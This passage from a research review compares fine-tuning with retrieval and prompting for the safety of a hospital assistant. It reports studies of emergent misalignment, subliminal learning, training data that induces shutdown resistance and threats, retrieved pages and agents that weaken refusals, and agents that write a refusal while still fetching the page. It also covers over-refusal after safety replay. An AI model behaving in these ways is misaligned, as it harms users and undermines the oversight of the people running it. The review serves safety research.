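| Selecting animals by sex | Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Users' privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Dangerous acts described as facts | Physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

General tests would have missed nearly all of this, since none of the trained models gave more than 2% misaligned answers to the standard questions for emergent misalignment. Hospital data could cause the same problem, though nobody has shown that it does. Some drug doses rightly depend on a patient's sex, and a model trained on that data might wrongly let a nurse's sex affect the ward's staff rota.

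Bakman and colleagues trace the effect to how the model represents questions internally. Before training, the model already represented the questions about animals and those about people similarly, so training shifted both in the same direction. When the researchers reduced this similarity during training, misalignment fell in most cases.

The researchers had built the test questions to resemble the training questions, which makes the effect look larger than it would be on questions from real users. Rewording the questions reduced misalignment but did not remove it. They also tested existing data by picking 391 examples from the public dataset Dolly that involve choosing between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you fear a flat tyre. Models trained on these examples treated social groups less fairly than models trained on 391 random examples from the same dataset.

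Mixing up to 4,000 general safety examples into the 1,000 training examples did not reliably help. Adding 50 good answers about users' privacy returned the privacy problem to its original level, but a developer would need to know in advance that privacy was at risk.

Putting between two and 32 good examples in the prompt worked nearly as well, almost eliminating the misalignment except in one model on gender equality. An instruction to pay attention to the setting improved results on privacy by at most six points and sometimes worsened them on the other subjects. Context can therefore repair this kind of damage. The researchers did not put the 1,000 animal examples in a prompt, so they did not test whether context can also cause it.

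### Preferences passed on through numbers

Sometimes the training data has no visible connection to the behaviour it causes. Cloud and colleagues described one such effect, subliminal learning, in 2025. Researchers tell a model that it loves wolves, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the numbers from its answers and train a second copy of the same model on them. The second copy may then answer "wolf" far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues reported that misalignment could pass from model to model in the same way, which would matter to anyone who trains one model on another's output.

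The effect occurs in open-weight models, but its strength varies. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with animals and added actors and politicians. They trained each model on 10,000 number lists. In the most striking case, Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% after training on neutral numbers. For some animals, training on the numbers meant to promote them made the model name them less often. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a French model. Checking the data would not have helped, because a simple classifier could hardly tell the lists that carried a preference from the neutral ones.

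Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA's rank sets how many independent directions its added matrices can use. The preference transferred most strongly at intermediate ranks, weakened at very low and very high ones, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the text around the question. At rank 32, a Qwen model trained on numbers generated by a wolf-loving model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the conversation began with the standard instruction used in training. Without that instruction, the share was 12.9%, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%.

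The replication is not evidence against this argument, because it used LoRA at rank 8 throughout. The low rank may also explain its finding about Ministral, since Nief and colleagues found that a preference for eagles passed on weakly in Qwen at rank 8 and strongly at rank 64. However, Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, though OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

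The hospital would probably use LoRA, so calling the effect an artefact of LoRA should not reassure it much. Its assistant would also begin every conversation with the same standard instruction, which is the condition in which the preference appears. Full fine-tuning avoided the problem in these experiments, but it destroyed refusals much faster than LoRA in the experiments of Guo, Chen and colleagues.

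The replication used the numbers only for training and did not test whether an unchanged model would start to favour wolves after reading the same lists in its prompt. I'd guess the effect would be much weaker, because a prompt holds fewer examples and the lists give a reader almost no evidence about wolves.

### Checking the data before training

Reading the training data is a poor way to predict such side effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes or selects about 150 questions and answers, trains a small model on them, and keeps the sets that look natural but produce a chosen behaviour. The search yielded 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and threatening the user. Of these datasets, 72% had the same effect on all five other models the researchers tried.

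Machine-learning researchers then read samples from each dataset and picked the behaviour they thought it would cause. The 21 who passed an attention check were right in 63% of trials. Guessing would have been right in 50%, because many datasets caused several of the eight behaviours. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right in 86%, partly because it often chose resistance to shutdown, which two-thirds of the datasets in the test caused.

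The effects were often modest, and some did not recur when Ye and colleagues trained on the same data again. Their system deliberately searched for these datasets, so the number it found does not show how common they are in the data organisations actually use. The researchers also report that Anthropic found training data on business skills had accidentally made Claude Opus 4.7, a leading commercial model, more dishonest. Anthropic changed the training of Opus 4.8 as a result. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, suspects that dropping this training also made the newer model easier to manipulate through malicious text in its context.

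### Prompting against careful fine-tuning

A defender of fine-tuning could object that most of these losses come from careless training. A hospital that cares about safety would use a fine-tuning method designed to preserve it, so prompting should be compared with that kind of method.

The best evidence for this reply comes from Alssum and colleagues, who treat the loss of refusals as a case of forgetting and borrow remedies from research on models that learn one task after another. One of these, dark experience replay, keeps a few hundred safety examples together with the scores z that the safe model gave to each possible next word. During training it minimises

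(error on the new task) + λ ‖f(x) − z‖²,

where f(x) stands for the current model's scores on a stored example x, and λ sets how much weight safety gets. After the maths training, the unsafe response rate was 0.5% instead of 66%. Accuracy on maths was 22.0% instead of 24.8%, a difference that a test of 500 questions can hardly separate from noise. The method worked about as well after training on film reviews and on programming.

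Training with replay also increased unnecessary refusals. In a version of the experiment where the maths data included some harmful examples, the model trained with replay refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary training. On a ward, such requests would include many reasonable questions about morphine. With another method, which keeps the model's internal states close to the original ones and stores no safety examples, the model refused only 3.0% but lost more accuracy in maths.

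Replay also depends on choosing the right examples. Paramkusham tried a simpler form of it with a collection of preferred assistant answers, most of which are helpful replies to ordinary questions. This made the two safety-trained models less safe. In Gemma, it raised the share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse after healthcare training by another 45 percentage points. Training on the collection alone raised that share from 1.5% to 24.5%. By contrast, the safety examples in *Unforgotten Safety* included 5,000 harmful requests with detailed refusals.

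There is weaker evidence that a different training objective would help. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six objectives on the same tasks and concluded that some protect much better than ordinary fine-tuning when there is a lot of training data, but their averages over all amounts of data barely support this. After maths training, jailbreaks succeeded 8.5% of the time with ordinary fine-tuning and 6.8% with the best alternative, in which the model was also trained on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. A method that penalises departures from the original model did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, at 11.5%. On the other three tasks, the rates for all six objectives were between 10.8% and 12.4%, with overlapping margins of error.

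The objection is therefore right about refusals, since dark experience replay and SafeAnchor prevented most of the loss in the models they were tested on. A comparison that leaves the fine-tuned model without such protection will exaggerate the advantage of prompting. But these methods protect the behaviour that their safety examples cover, and context confusion persisted despite thousands of general safety examples. A developer who doesn't know which behaviour is at risk cannot choose examples to protect it.

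Neither *SafeAnchor* nor *Unforgotten Safety* includes a model adapted through its context. The untouched model's score of 91.4 doesn't measure the safety of prompting, because that model was given no guidelines, worked examples or retrieved pages. Adding them could lower its score too.

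## Retrieving ordinary documents from Wikipedia and the web

Adding ordinary documents to a prompt can make a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, even though its weights stay the same. The effect ranges from almost nothing to tens of percentage points, depending on the model, whether the documents contain the answer, and the software that fetches them. The documents in these experiments are real, unaltered pages, so this problem is separate from deliberate document poisoning.

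This rules out the simplest argument for adapting a model through its context, which is that a model stays as safe as it was if its weights don't change. It doesn't settle whether adapting through context is safer than fine-tuning, because only one of the experiments includes a model fine-tuned for its task, and that model also uses retrieval.

### Five Wikipedia paragraphs

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered once from its own knowledge and once with five paragraphs from English Wikipedia, which a keyword search selected from about 20 million. The prompt told the model to use only those paragraphs. Letting the model use its own knowledge as well made almost no difference to the results. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

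Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers when they were given the retrieved paragraphs. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and they spread from seven categories of harm to all 16. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behavior barely changed.

The content of the documents is an obvious possible cause of the unsafe answers. For example, Wikipedia's descriptions of famous malware can help answer a request for malware. An and colleagues had two models check the paragraphs and counted a set of five as unsafe if both models flagged at least one paragraph in it. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for six of the models. The last column is the average of the two before it, weighted by how often each kind of set came up.

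| Model | No documents | Safe set | Unsafe set | All sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 | 12.8 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 | 37.1 |

For Llama-3-8B, the sum is

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.5% + 1.7% ≈ 9.2%.

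An unsafe set of documents made an unsafe answer four times as likely, but such sets were so rare that 82% of the unsafe answers followed safe sets. If the hospital screened out every unsafe set, and the affected questions then got unsafe answers as often as the rest, the rate of unsafe answers would fall only from 9.2% to 7.9%.

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that the model gave when its documents were safe. In some, the model put harmless information to a harmful use. For example, it turned a page about police who track vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In others, it ignored the instruction to use only the documents and added harmful details from its own knowledge, which it would have withheld if asked the question without the documents.

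They suspect that safety training is partly to blame. Developers mostly train models to refuse requests that come on their own, which look different from a request to summarise some documents. Once the model starts the summary, it responds as helpfully as it can. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the finding that even one paragraph noticeably changed the models' behaviour and that more paragraphs made it worse.

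Gemma-7B was bad at using documents, which is why retrieval appeared not to affect its safety. On 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved paragraphs, it got 42.5% right and refused 22.2%, while the other ten models got between 64% and 78% right. A hospital that measured only harmful answers might pick a model like Gemma for its safety and then find that it often failed to answer questions from the hospital's drug formulary.

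Retrieved documents can also make an attack less effective. An and colleagues used an automated search to find strings that made Llama-3-8B answer harmful questions when the prompt contained no documents. Most of these strings stopped working once the prompt included retrieved paragraphs. Strings optimised with the documents in the prompt worked better, but they became somewhat less effective because adding them to the question changed which documents the system retrieved.

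The percentages also depend on how harm is defined. The 16 categories include tailored financial advice and the unauthorised practice of law, which were among Llama-3-8B's weakest areas even without documents. An and colleagues acknowledge that answering legal questions may be acceptable for a system built on a library of statutes. The same applies to medical advice from a hospital assistant, so its developers would need their own definition of harm before they could use the percentages.

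### Pages with and without the answer

A paragraph can be safe in itself and still contain part of what a harmful question asks for. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated the two by choosing the documents themselves instead of leaving the choice to a search program. A Claude model read Wikipedia articles and wrote harmful questions that each article could help answer. They then put 346 of these questions to five open models, with between seven and 14 billion weights, under four conditions:

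- no documents
- an article that contains at least part of the answer
- related articles that do not contain the answer
- random articles on harmless subjects, such as birds or gardening

Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted a response as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers judged it harmful. All five models gave harmful responses most often when they had the article with the answer. Random articles led to the fewest harmful responses, fewer even than no documents. A long prompt therefore does not by itself weaken refusals, at least at the tested lengths of up to three articles of 12,000 characters each.

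Related articles that didn't contain the answer clearly increased harmful responses only in Qwen2.5-7B. Phi gave slightly more than it did without documents, though still very few, and Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave about as many or fewer. Without documents, Qwen refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent. With related articles, it noted that they didn't contain the information, then listed steps from its own knowledge.

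Indira Saravanan and Fraser also measured accuracy, meaning whether a response contained the specific harmful content of the reference answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Related articles | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
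| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

These figures measure accuracy, not harmful behaviour, and they are higher than the rates the classifiers gave. Some accurate responses describe a historical event or a non-violent crime that the classifiers let through, and others carry a disclaimer about educational use. Accuracy also exaggerates how much the article changes a model's willingness to help. The reference answer comes from that article, so a willing model without it may fail because it doesn't know the particular name or method.

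The low rates with random articles also need careful interpretation, because many of those refusals were about missing information. Without documents, Phi refused a question about causing fatal car accidents as inappropriate. With random articles, it apologised that its documents were about gardening and did not mention the subject. Both responses are harmless, but the second does not show that the model would still refuse if the search found a more relevant page.

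The classifiers often disagreed. Google's ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of responses about fraud and scams, while WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged 16.2%. The pattern across the four conditions was much the same for each classifier, so the ordering of the conditions is more reliable than any single rate.

### How far the two studies conflict

Both studies found that documents containing harmful information reduce safety the most, but their results for harmless documents differ. An and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 7.9% when it was given safe documents. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the newer Llama-3.1-8B gave no more harmful responses with related articles than with none.

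Part of the gap probably comes from how the studies defined a safe document. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had a model confirm that the related articles did not answer the question. An and colleagues called a paragraph unsafe only if two judges agreed, and they acknowledge that Llama Guard is not very accurate on documents. Some of their safe sets may therefore have contained useful pieces of an answer.

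The questions also differ. *RAG-Safety-Bench* excludes requests to write harmful content and requests for legal or medical advice. In one case that An and colleagues describe, the model used a page on how to counter climate change denial to help write a speech promoting such denial. A related page is enough for that kind of request, but it is much less useful for a question whose answer is a particular substance or procedure, unless the model already has the information needed to answer it.

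Another experiment supports the result for Qwen. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) gave the same Qwen2.5-7B model Wikipedia passages for 313 harmful requests, and the share of harmful answers rose from 14.3% to 51.0%. It rose from 8.8% to 17.3% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 1.9% to 11.4% for an eight-billion-weight Mistral model. They did not check which passages contained answers, so their experiment also shows an overall increase but not its cause.

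*RAG-Safety-Bench* therefore narrows the earlier claim without refuting it. Harmless documents can lead some models to reveal harmful knowledge they already have, but much of the danger in an ordinary library may come from pages that look harmless and contain the answer. The second case is more relevant to a hospital, because a guideline on opioids has to state which doses are dangerous, and removing that page would defeat the purpose of the assistant.

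### Agents that search for themselves

The models in those tests received their documents automatically. An agent is a model that can take actions through software, such as searching, and can decide when to do so. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built agents from five small models and let them search either Wikipedia or the open web. They also tested copies of the open models with weights edited to remove refusals. The table gives the percentage refused from one of their two sets of harmful requests.

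| Model | Alone | Wikipedia agent | Web agent | Edited weights, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90 | 62 | 67 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82 | 65 | 62 | 58 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 88 | 63 | 61 | 24 |
| Mistral-7B | 86 | 57 | 57 | 46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75 | 68 | 57 | – |

Refusals fell in every case. The agents also gave better answers. On questions about Wikipedia, the Llama agent scored 2.95 out of 5 for answer quality, against 2.15 for the model alone.

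Yu and colleagues write that agents built on safety-trained models often behave less safely than copies of those models whose weights were edited to remove refusals. Their figures support this for questions about social bias, where several agents refused less often than the edited copy. On the two sets of harmful requests, no agent refused less often than the edited copy; access to search weakened refusals, but less than the edit did.

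They then varied the search, using the Llama model. Retrieving one document caused most of the loss in safety, and retrieving up to ten at each of four steps added little. Improving the search so that it found 49.7% of the relevant documents instead of 16.8% did not make the agent less safe. On 250 harmless prompts, the safety scores of the agent and the plain model were indistinguishable.

Telling the agents to consider ethics before searching and to check their answers afterwards helped, but usually did not restore the refusal rates the models had on their own. With web search, the instruction raised Gemma's refusal rate from 61% to 79%, compared with 88% for Gemma alone. The instruction made little difference to Qwen and Mistral with the same search software.

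Yu and colleagues suggest that the agent's standing instructions may matter as much as the documents. Phrases such as "search the web" and "summarize content" direct the model towards finishing a task. Their experiments can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the retrieved text, because an agent differs from a plain model in both.

### The same page, pasted or fetched

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, set out to separate the effect of a web page from the effect of fetching it. They saved 1,405 real pages related to 320 harmful requests and gave eight open models the same copies in different ways. Every prompt began with an instruction to avoid harmful or illegal content. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The table gives the averages over the eight models.

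| What the model received | Mean harm |
|---|---|
| The harmful request alone | 1.80 |
| The request, with an unrelated page to fetch | 1.72 |
| A related page, fetched before the request arrived | 2.44 |
| The request, with a related page pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| The request, with a related page to fetch | 2.66 |

Pasting in a related page raised the score by 0.67, and having the model fetch the page added another 0.19, so most of the increase came from having the text in the context. Three of the eight models scored slightly higher with the pasted page than with the fetched one. Across all eight, the share of responses scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% with no page to 47.1% with a fetched page.

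The timing of the fetch mattered too. The score was 0.22 lower when the model fetched the page for a harmless request and received the harmful request in the next turn than when a single message contained both. Nawal and colleagues call the difference a commitment bias. When one message contains both requests, the model has already begun to carry out the harmful one by fetching the page, which makes it less likely to refuse. An unrelated harmless exchange before the request lowered the score by only about a third as much, so the extra turn does not fully explain the difference.

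### Relevance, timing and stance

Nawal and colleagues also sorted the related pages by stance, from those that oppose the harmful act to those that provide exactly what the request asks for. They summarise their results as

increase in harm = α + βB + γs.

Here α is the effect of a relevant page that opposes the act. B is 1 if the model fetches the page in response to the harmful request and 0 if it fetched the page earlier. The stance s ranges from 0 for an opposing page to 1 for a page that fully provides the harmful content.

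The averages allow a rough estimate of each term. β is 0.22, the effect of timing. γ is 0.66, the difference between the scores for fetched pages that provided the content (2.91) and opposing pages (2.25). If timing matters equally for every kind of page, α is about 0.23, because opposing pages scored 0.45 higher than no page and timing accounts for 0.22 of that.

The formula is only approximate. For a neutral page, with s = 0.5, it predicts an increase of 0.23 + 0.22 + 0.33 = 0.78, but the measured increase was 0.91. Most of the rise across stance levels came between the opposing pages and the next level up, and the three middle levels scored almost the same. Each stance level needed different pages, so differences in length, authority and vocabulary may account for some of γ.

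The term α is surprising because pages that warn against an act made seven of the eight models more likely to help with it, reliably so in five. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat when it had no page, but wrote a detailed one after reading a fire warden's page on evacuation and reporting incidents. Nawal and colleagues describe the average effect as a 25% increase in harm, but that percentage depends on the scale starting at 1, so the increase of 0.45 points is easier to interpret.

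The threat could not have come from the fire warden's page, which contained nothing like it. The harmful details in such responses often did not appear on the retrieved page. Hiding the topic-specific words made the models refuse again, and the effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the warnings with unrelated pages. This suggests that a related page leads the model to draw on knowledge it already has, much as An and colleagues described.

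These results weaken one apparent advantage of retrieval, that a page enters only the conversations it is relevant to. Relevance makes a page dangerous, and the search program selects for relevance. If someone asks the hospital's assistant how to poison a patient, the search will look for pages on poisoning, and the assistant becomes less likely to refuse when refusing matters most. The porter who wants a limerick is unaffected.

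Filtering the pages did not solve the problem. Given only the page, Llama Guard 3 flagged 39.4% of the pages that directly provided harmful content and 18.8% of those that opposed it. Given the request and the page together, it flagged 86.1% of the harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones. When the request was to summarise the same pages, it flagged only 35%, which suggests its decisions depended mainly on the request. For the hospital, checking the question along with the page looks more useful than removing every page that mentions overdoses.

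### Whether the agent fetches the page at all

A safe agent could refuse a harmful request before it reads anything. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested whether seven open models do this, using 296 harmful requests that each included the address of a page that would help. The models fetched the page at least 95% of the time when asked only to summarise it, but when the request was harmful, the rate ranged from 7.8% for Mistral-7B to 89.9% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. The commercial models GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched the page for 21% to 44% of the harmful requests.

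After a model fetched a page, 74.5% of its responses were harmful on average. This figure overstates the page's effect, because a model tends to fetch pages for requests it would have helped with anyway. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, gave harmful responses to 60.1% of the requests for which it fetched the page and to none of those for which it didn't. The page may have caused some of that difference, but the model's choice of when to fetch must have contributed too.

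Mistral-7B, by contrast, hardly ever fetched the page. It answered many requests from its own knowledge, and 67.2% of all its responses were harmful. Counting only harmful responses that followed retrieval would have put the figure at 7.8%.

An agent that refuses a request in writing may still have acted on it. In 33.6% of the cases where a model fetched a page for a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal. Fetching a page does no damage by itself, but an agent with other tools could write a refusal and still send the message or place the order it was asked to.

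### Newer commercial models

Most of these results come from small open models, and stronger commercial ones have usually been less affected. When Nawal and colleagues repeated the test of opposing pages on six commercial models, the score rose in all six. It rose by only 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, which had refused nearly everything to begin with, and by 0.39 and 0.61 points for two Gemini models. With DeepSeek-V3, the effect of timing reversed, and fetching the page in advance made the responses more harmful.

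The most recent evidence comes from research agents for chemistry and biology. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) ran four OpenAI models inside five such agents. Each agent gives the model instructions, scientific databases and software tools but does not change its weights. They sent 50 requests for ways to make a chemical more harmful, each three times. An attack counted as successful if at least one of the three responses was harmful. The table gives the change in attack success rate from the same model on its own, in percentage points.

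| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 gave a harmful response to 2% of the requests on its own and to 72% inside DrugAgent. None of the agents made GPT-6-Luna less safe on these plain requests, so adding tools and text does not always make a model less safe.

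GPT-6-Luna was less robust when Lee and colleagues attacked it with a program that rewords each request based on the model's previous replies. The program succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-6-Luna alone and on 8% to 30% when the model ran inside the agents. With GPT-5.5, it succeeded on 2% of requests against the model alone and on 38% to 60% inside the agents.

With only 50 requests, a difference of two points is a single request. The measure also counts an agent as harmless if it tries to help but gets the chemistry wrong. A larger problem is that these agents combine instructions, tools, retrieved text and repeated calls to the model, and Lee and colleagues say they do not yet know which of these causes the changes. DrugAgent's results show that leaving the weights unchanged did not protect GPT-5.2, but they can't be attributed to retrieval.

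### What a fine-tuned control would add

None of the main comparisons includes a model fine-tuned on the same documents. In a separate study, Guo, Chen and colleagues measured an unsafe response rate of 44.8% after they used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 ordinary examples, compared with 9.2% with Wikipedia. These rates can't show which method did more harm, because the untouched models already differed (6.2% and 0.3%, respectively) and the two studies used different questions and different training or reference material.

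*SafeSearch* comes closest to providing a control. Zhan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train search agents on about 79,000 general-knowledge questions, rewarding correct answers. They compared the trained agents with untrained versions of the same models. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns show the percentage of harmful answers on two sets of harmful requests, and the third shows the percentage of trivia questions answered correctly.

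| System | Harmful, set 1 | Harmful, set 2 | Trivia correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 16.2 | 14.3 | 39.2 |
| Passages always added | 44.3 | 51.0 | 48.8 |
| Search agent, original weights | 29.1 | 27.3 | 45.5 |
| Search agent, trained with PPO | 32.4 | 36.3 | 54.9 |
| Search agent, trained with GRPO | 23.0 | 20.0 | 54.7 |
| Search agent, PPO with safety rewards | 2.2 | 0.2 | 54.9 |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that training search agents for accuracy makes them more harmful. The result with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, supports this conclusion. But the agent trained with GRPO, another such algorithm, was safer than the untrained agent and almost as accurate as the PPO agent. Its training included a stronger penalty for departing from the original model, which may explain the difference.

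Giving this model search without changing its weights reduced safety more than the PPO training did afterwards. Search added about 13 points of harm on each set, and PPO then added three on the first and nine on the second. The simplest form of retrieval, which adds passages to every question, was more harmful and less accurate than any of the trained agents. Compared with the untrained agent, which could choose not to search, it was also more harmful but answered slightly more trivia questions correctly.

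This is evidence against assuming that the context route is safer, but it doesn't compare retrieval with fine-tuning. All the trained agents still searched, and Zhan and colleagues did not test the trained models without search. Training could have made the model itself less safe, or made it search more often for harmful material. The PPO agent did search more than the untrained one, and more of its searches were unsafe.

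The last row shows that changing the weights can restore safety. Zhan and colleagues added 12,204 harmful requests to the training and rewarded safe, helpful answers and safe searches. Harmful answers almost disappeared, and accuracy on the trivia questions didn't fall. Blocking unsafe searches or removing unsafe documents, without further training, helped much less. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, training models to refuse in plain text also made some of them fetch fewer pages for harmful requests, although they still fetched some.

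A proper control would use the same documents for fine-tuning and retrieval. The experimenter would train one copy of the model on questions and answers made from the documents, and let an equally skilled copy without that training search them. The experimenter should test the trained copy on the harmful requests both with and without search, since many hospitals combine the two methods.

Retrieval and fine-tuning also each need a control that separates the effect of the procedure from the effect of the documents. For retrieval, the control can be random pages, which lengthen the prompt without adding anything relevant. For fine-tuning, it can be training the model on its own answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that this damaged safety far less than training on harmless answers written by people, which suggests that new content causes most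 of the loss. If the same were true of the hospital's material, most of the harm from both routes would come from what the documents contain, and the experiment could show which route limits that harm better.

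## The same harmful medical advice in training and in the prompt

Kaplan trained a small model on 6,000 harmful medical answers, and it behaved worse on questions unrelated to medicine. Putting 100 answers from the same collection in the model's prompt instead had no detectable effect on its answers. He used the same model and test questions both times, so the study is close to a matched comparison, and it favours adapting the model through its prompt. But the training run contained far more bad advice than the prompt did. He also ran the prompt test only with the model's written reasoning switched on, a setting that hides most of the damage from training.

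### Bad advice and broad misbehaviour

In the best-known case of emergent misalignment, the harmful training examples were insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that bad advice has the same effect. The OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question, GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer, then asked them 44 test questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world.

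Training on wrong answers made the model misaligned whatever the subject, while training on correct answers did not. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This is a problem for a hospital because a pharmacist checking the data is more likely to miss a subtle error.

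The measure counts only answers that show malicious intent or promote illegal or unethical acts. But nearly a quarter of the test questions concern health, and a model trained on bad health advice could score badly on those just by giving more bad health advice. That objection doesn't apply to the model trained on car advice.

Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning, to check whether the trained copies had only picked up the manner of the model that wrote the wrong answers. o3-mini had no answers to copy, only a score that was higher when its own advice was inaccurate, and it still became misaligned.

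To find out how much bad data causes misalignment, the researchers kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the harmful share. Subtly wrong health answers caused mild misalignment at 25%, while insecure code needed 75%. Smaller models may tolerate more bad data. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), training data that was half bad medical advice and half ordinary chat caused negligible misalignment in models with eight and nine billion weights. The difference could also arise because the bad advice was mixed with chat on other subjects rather than with correct medical answers.

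GPT-4o's internal activity changed at a lower share of harmful training data than its behavior did. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate signals, and found one that responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding this signal to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies made them behave better. When 5% of the training data was harmful, the signal had already risen substantially, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test.

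The damage was easy to reverse in the one case tested. About 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment from a copy of the model trained on insecure code, and a similar number of correct health answers worked almost as well.

### How Kaplan measures a change in conduct

Kaplan worked mainly with Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion weights that can reason in writing before it answers. His main test, of self-interest, checks whether the model declines offers of more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs. He wrote 30 questions for this test and had another model phrase each in six ways, for a total of 180 probes. A second set of 180 probes tests whether the model would accept being stopped or modified, and a third set consists of 35 harmful requests.

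The aligned rate is the share of answers that a separate model classifies as aligned. On self-interest questions, an answer counts as aligned only if it clearly refuses the extra resource, so hedging lowers the rate. A fall in this rate is therefore a milder finding than the answers about bank robbery in the OpenAI study. Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight because the aligned rate had fallen on both in a preliminary run, while the average over seven kinds of behaviour had barely changed. He then wrote new questions for the main experiments, so that he was not testing the effect on the same answers that had led him to look for it.

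The null test compares the two samples that Kaplan takes from each version of a model. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the average difference over 40 versions was 0.6 points. The 95% interval excluded zero for two of the 40 versions, the number expected by chance.

The test has an 80% chance of detecting a real change of 2.8 standard errors. For Qwen with reasoning on, that is about 3 points on self-interest but at least 11 points on the harmful requests, so the test could miss a considerable drop in refusals.

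The training data came from a collection of medical questions that Turner and colleagues released in 2025, with a subtly harmful answer and a correct one for each. Kaplan always trained on 6,000 examples, in two passes with LoRA, and varied only how many of the answers were harmful. If A(s) is the aligned rate after training with harmful share s, then

drift = A(s) − A(0).

The reference is a model trained on correct answers to the same questions.

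For the prompt test, he left the weights unchanged and placed 100 exchanges from the same collection in the conversation before each probe, written as though the model had given those answers itself. He compared the results with those from the same model given 100 correct exchanges.

### Both routes with reasoning on

The table compares the two routes when all the material was harmful. The model could reason before answering in both cases.

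| Measure | 6,000 training examples | 100 examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Drift on self-interest | −12.1 points | +0.9 points |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions | 7% | 0% |

The 90% interval for the prompt's effect runs from −0.6 to +2.5 points, so a fall of close to 12 points is very unlikely. The classifier also flagged no harmful answers to the 194 medical questions the model completed. By my calculation, that rules out a true rate of harmful answers above about 2% for such questions, even allowing for those the classifier misses.

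However, the bad examples did sometimes make the model reason until it ran out of space, without answering. This happened on 46 of 240 medical questions (about one in five) and 55 of 790 probes, but never when the examples were correct.

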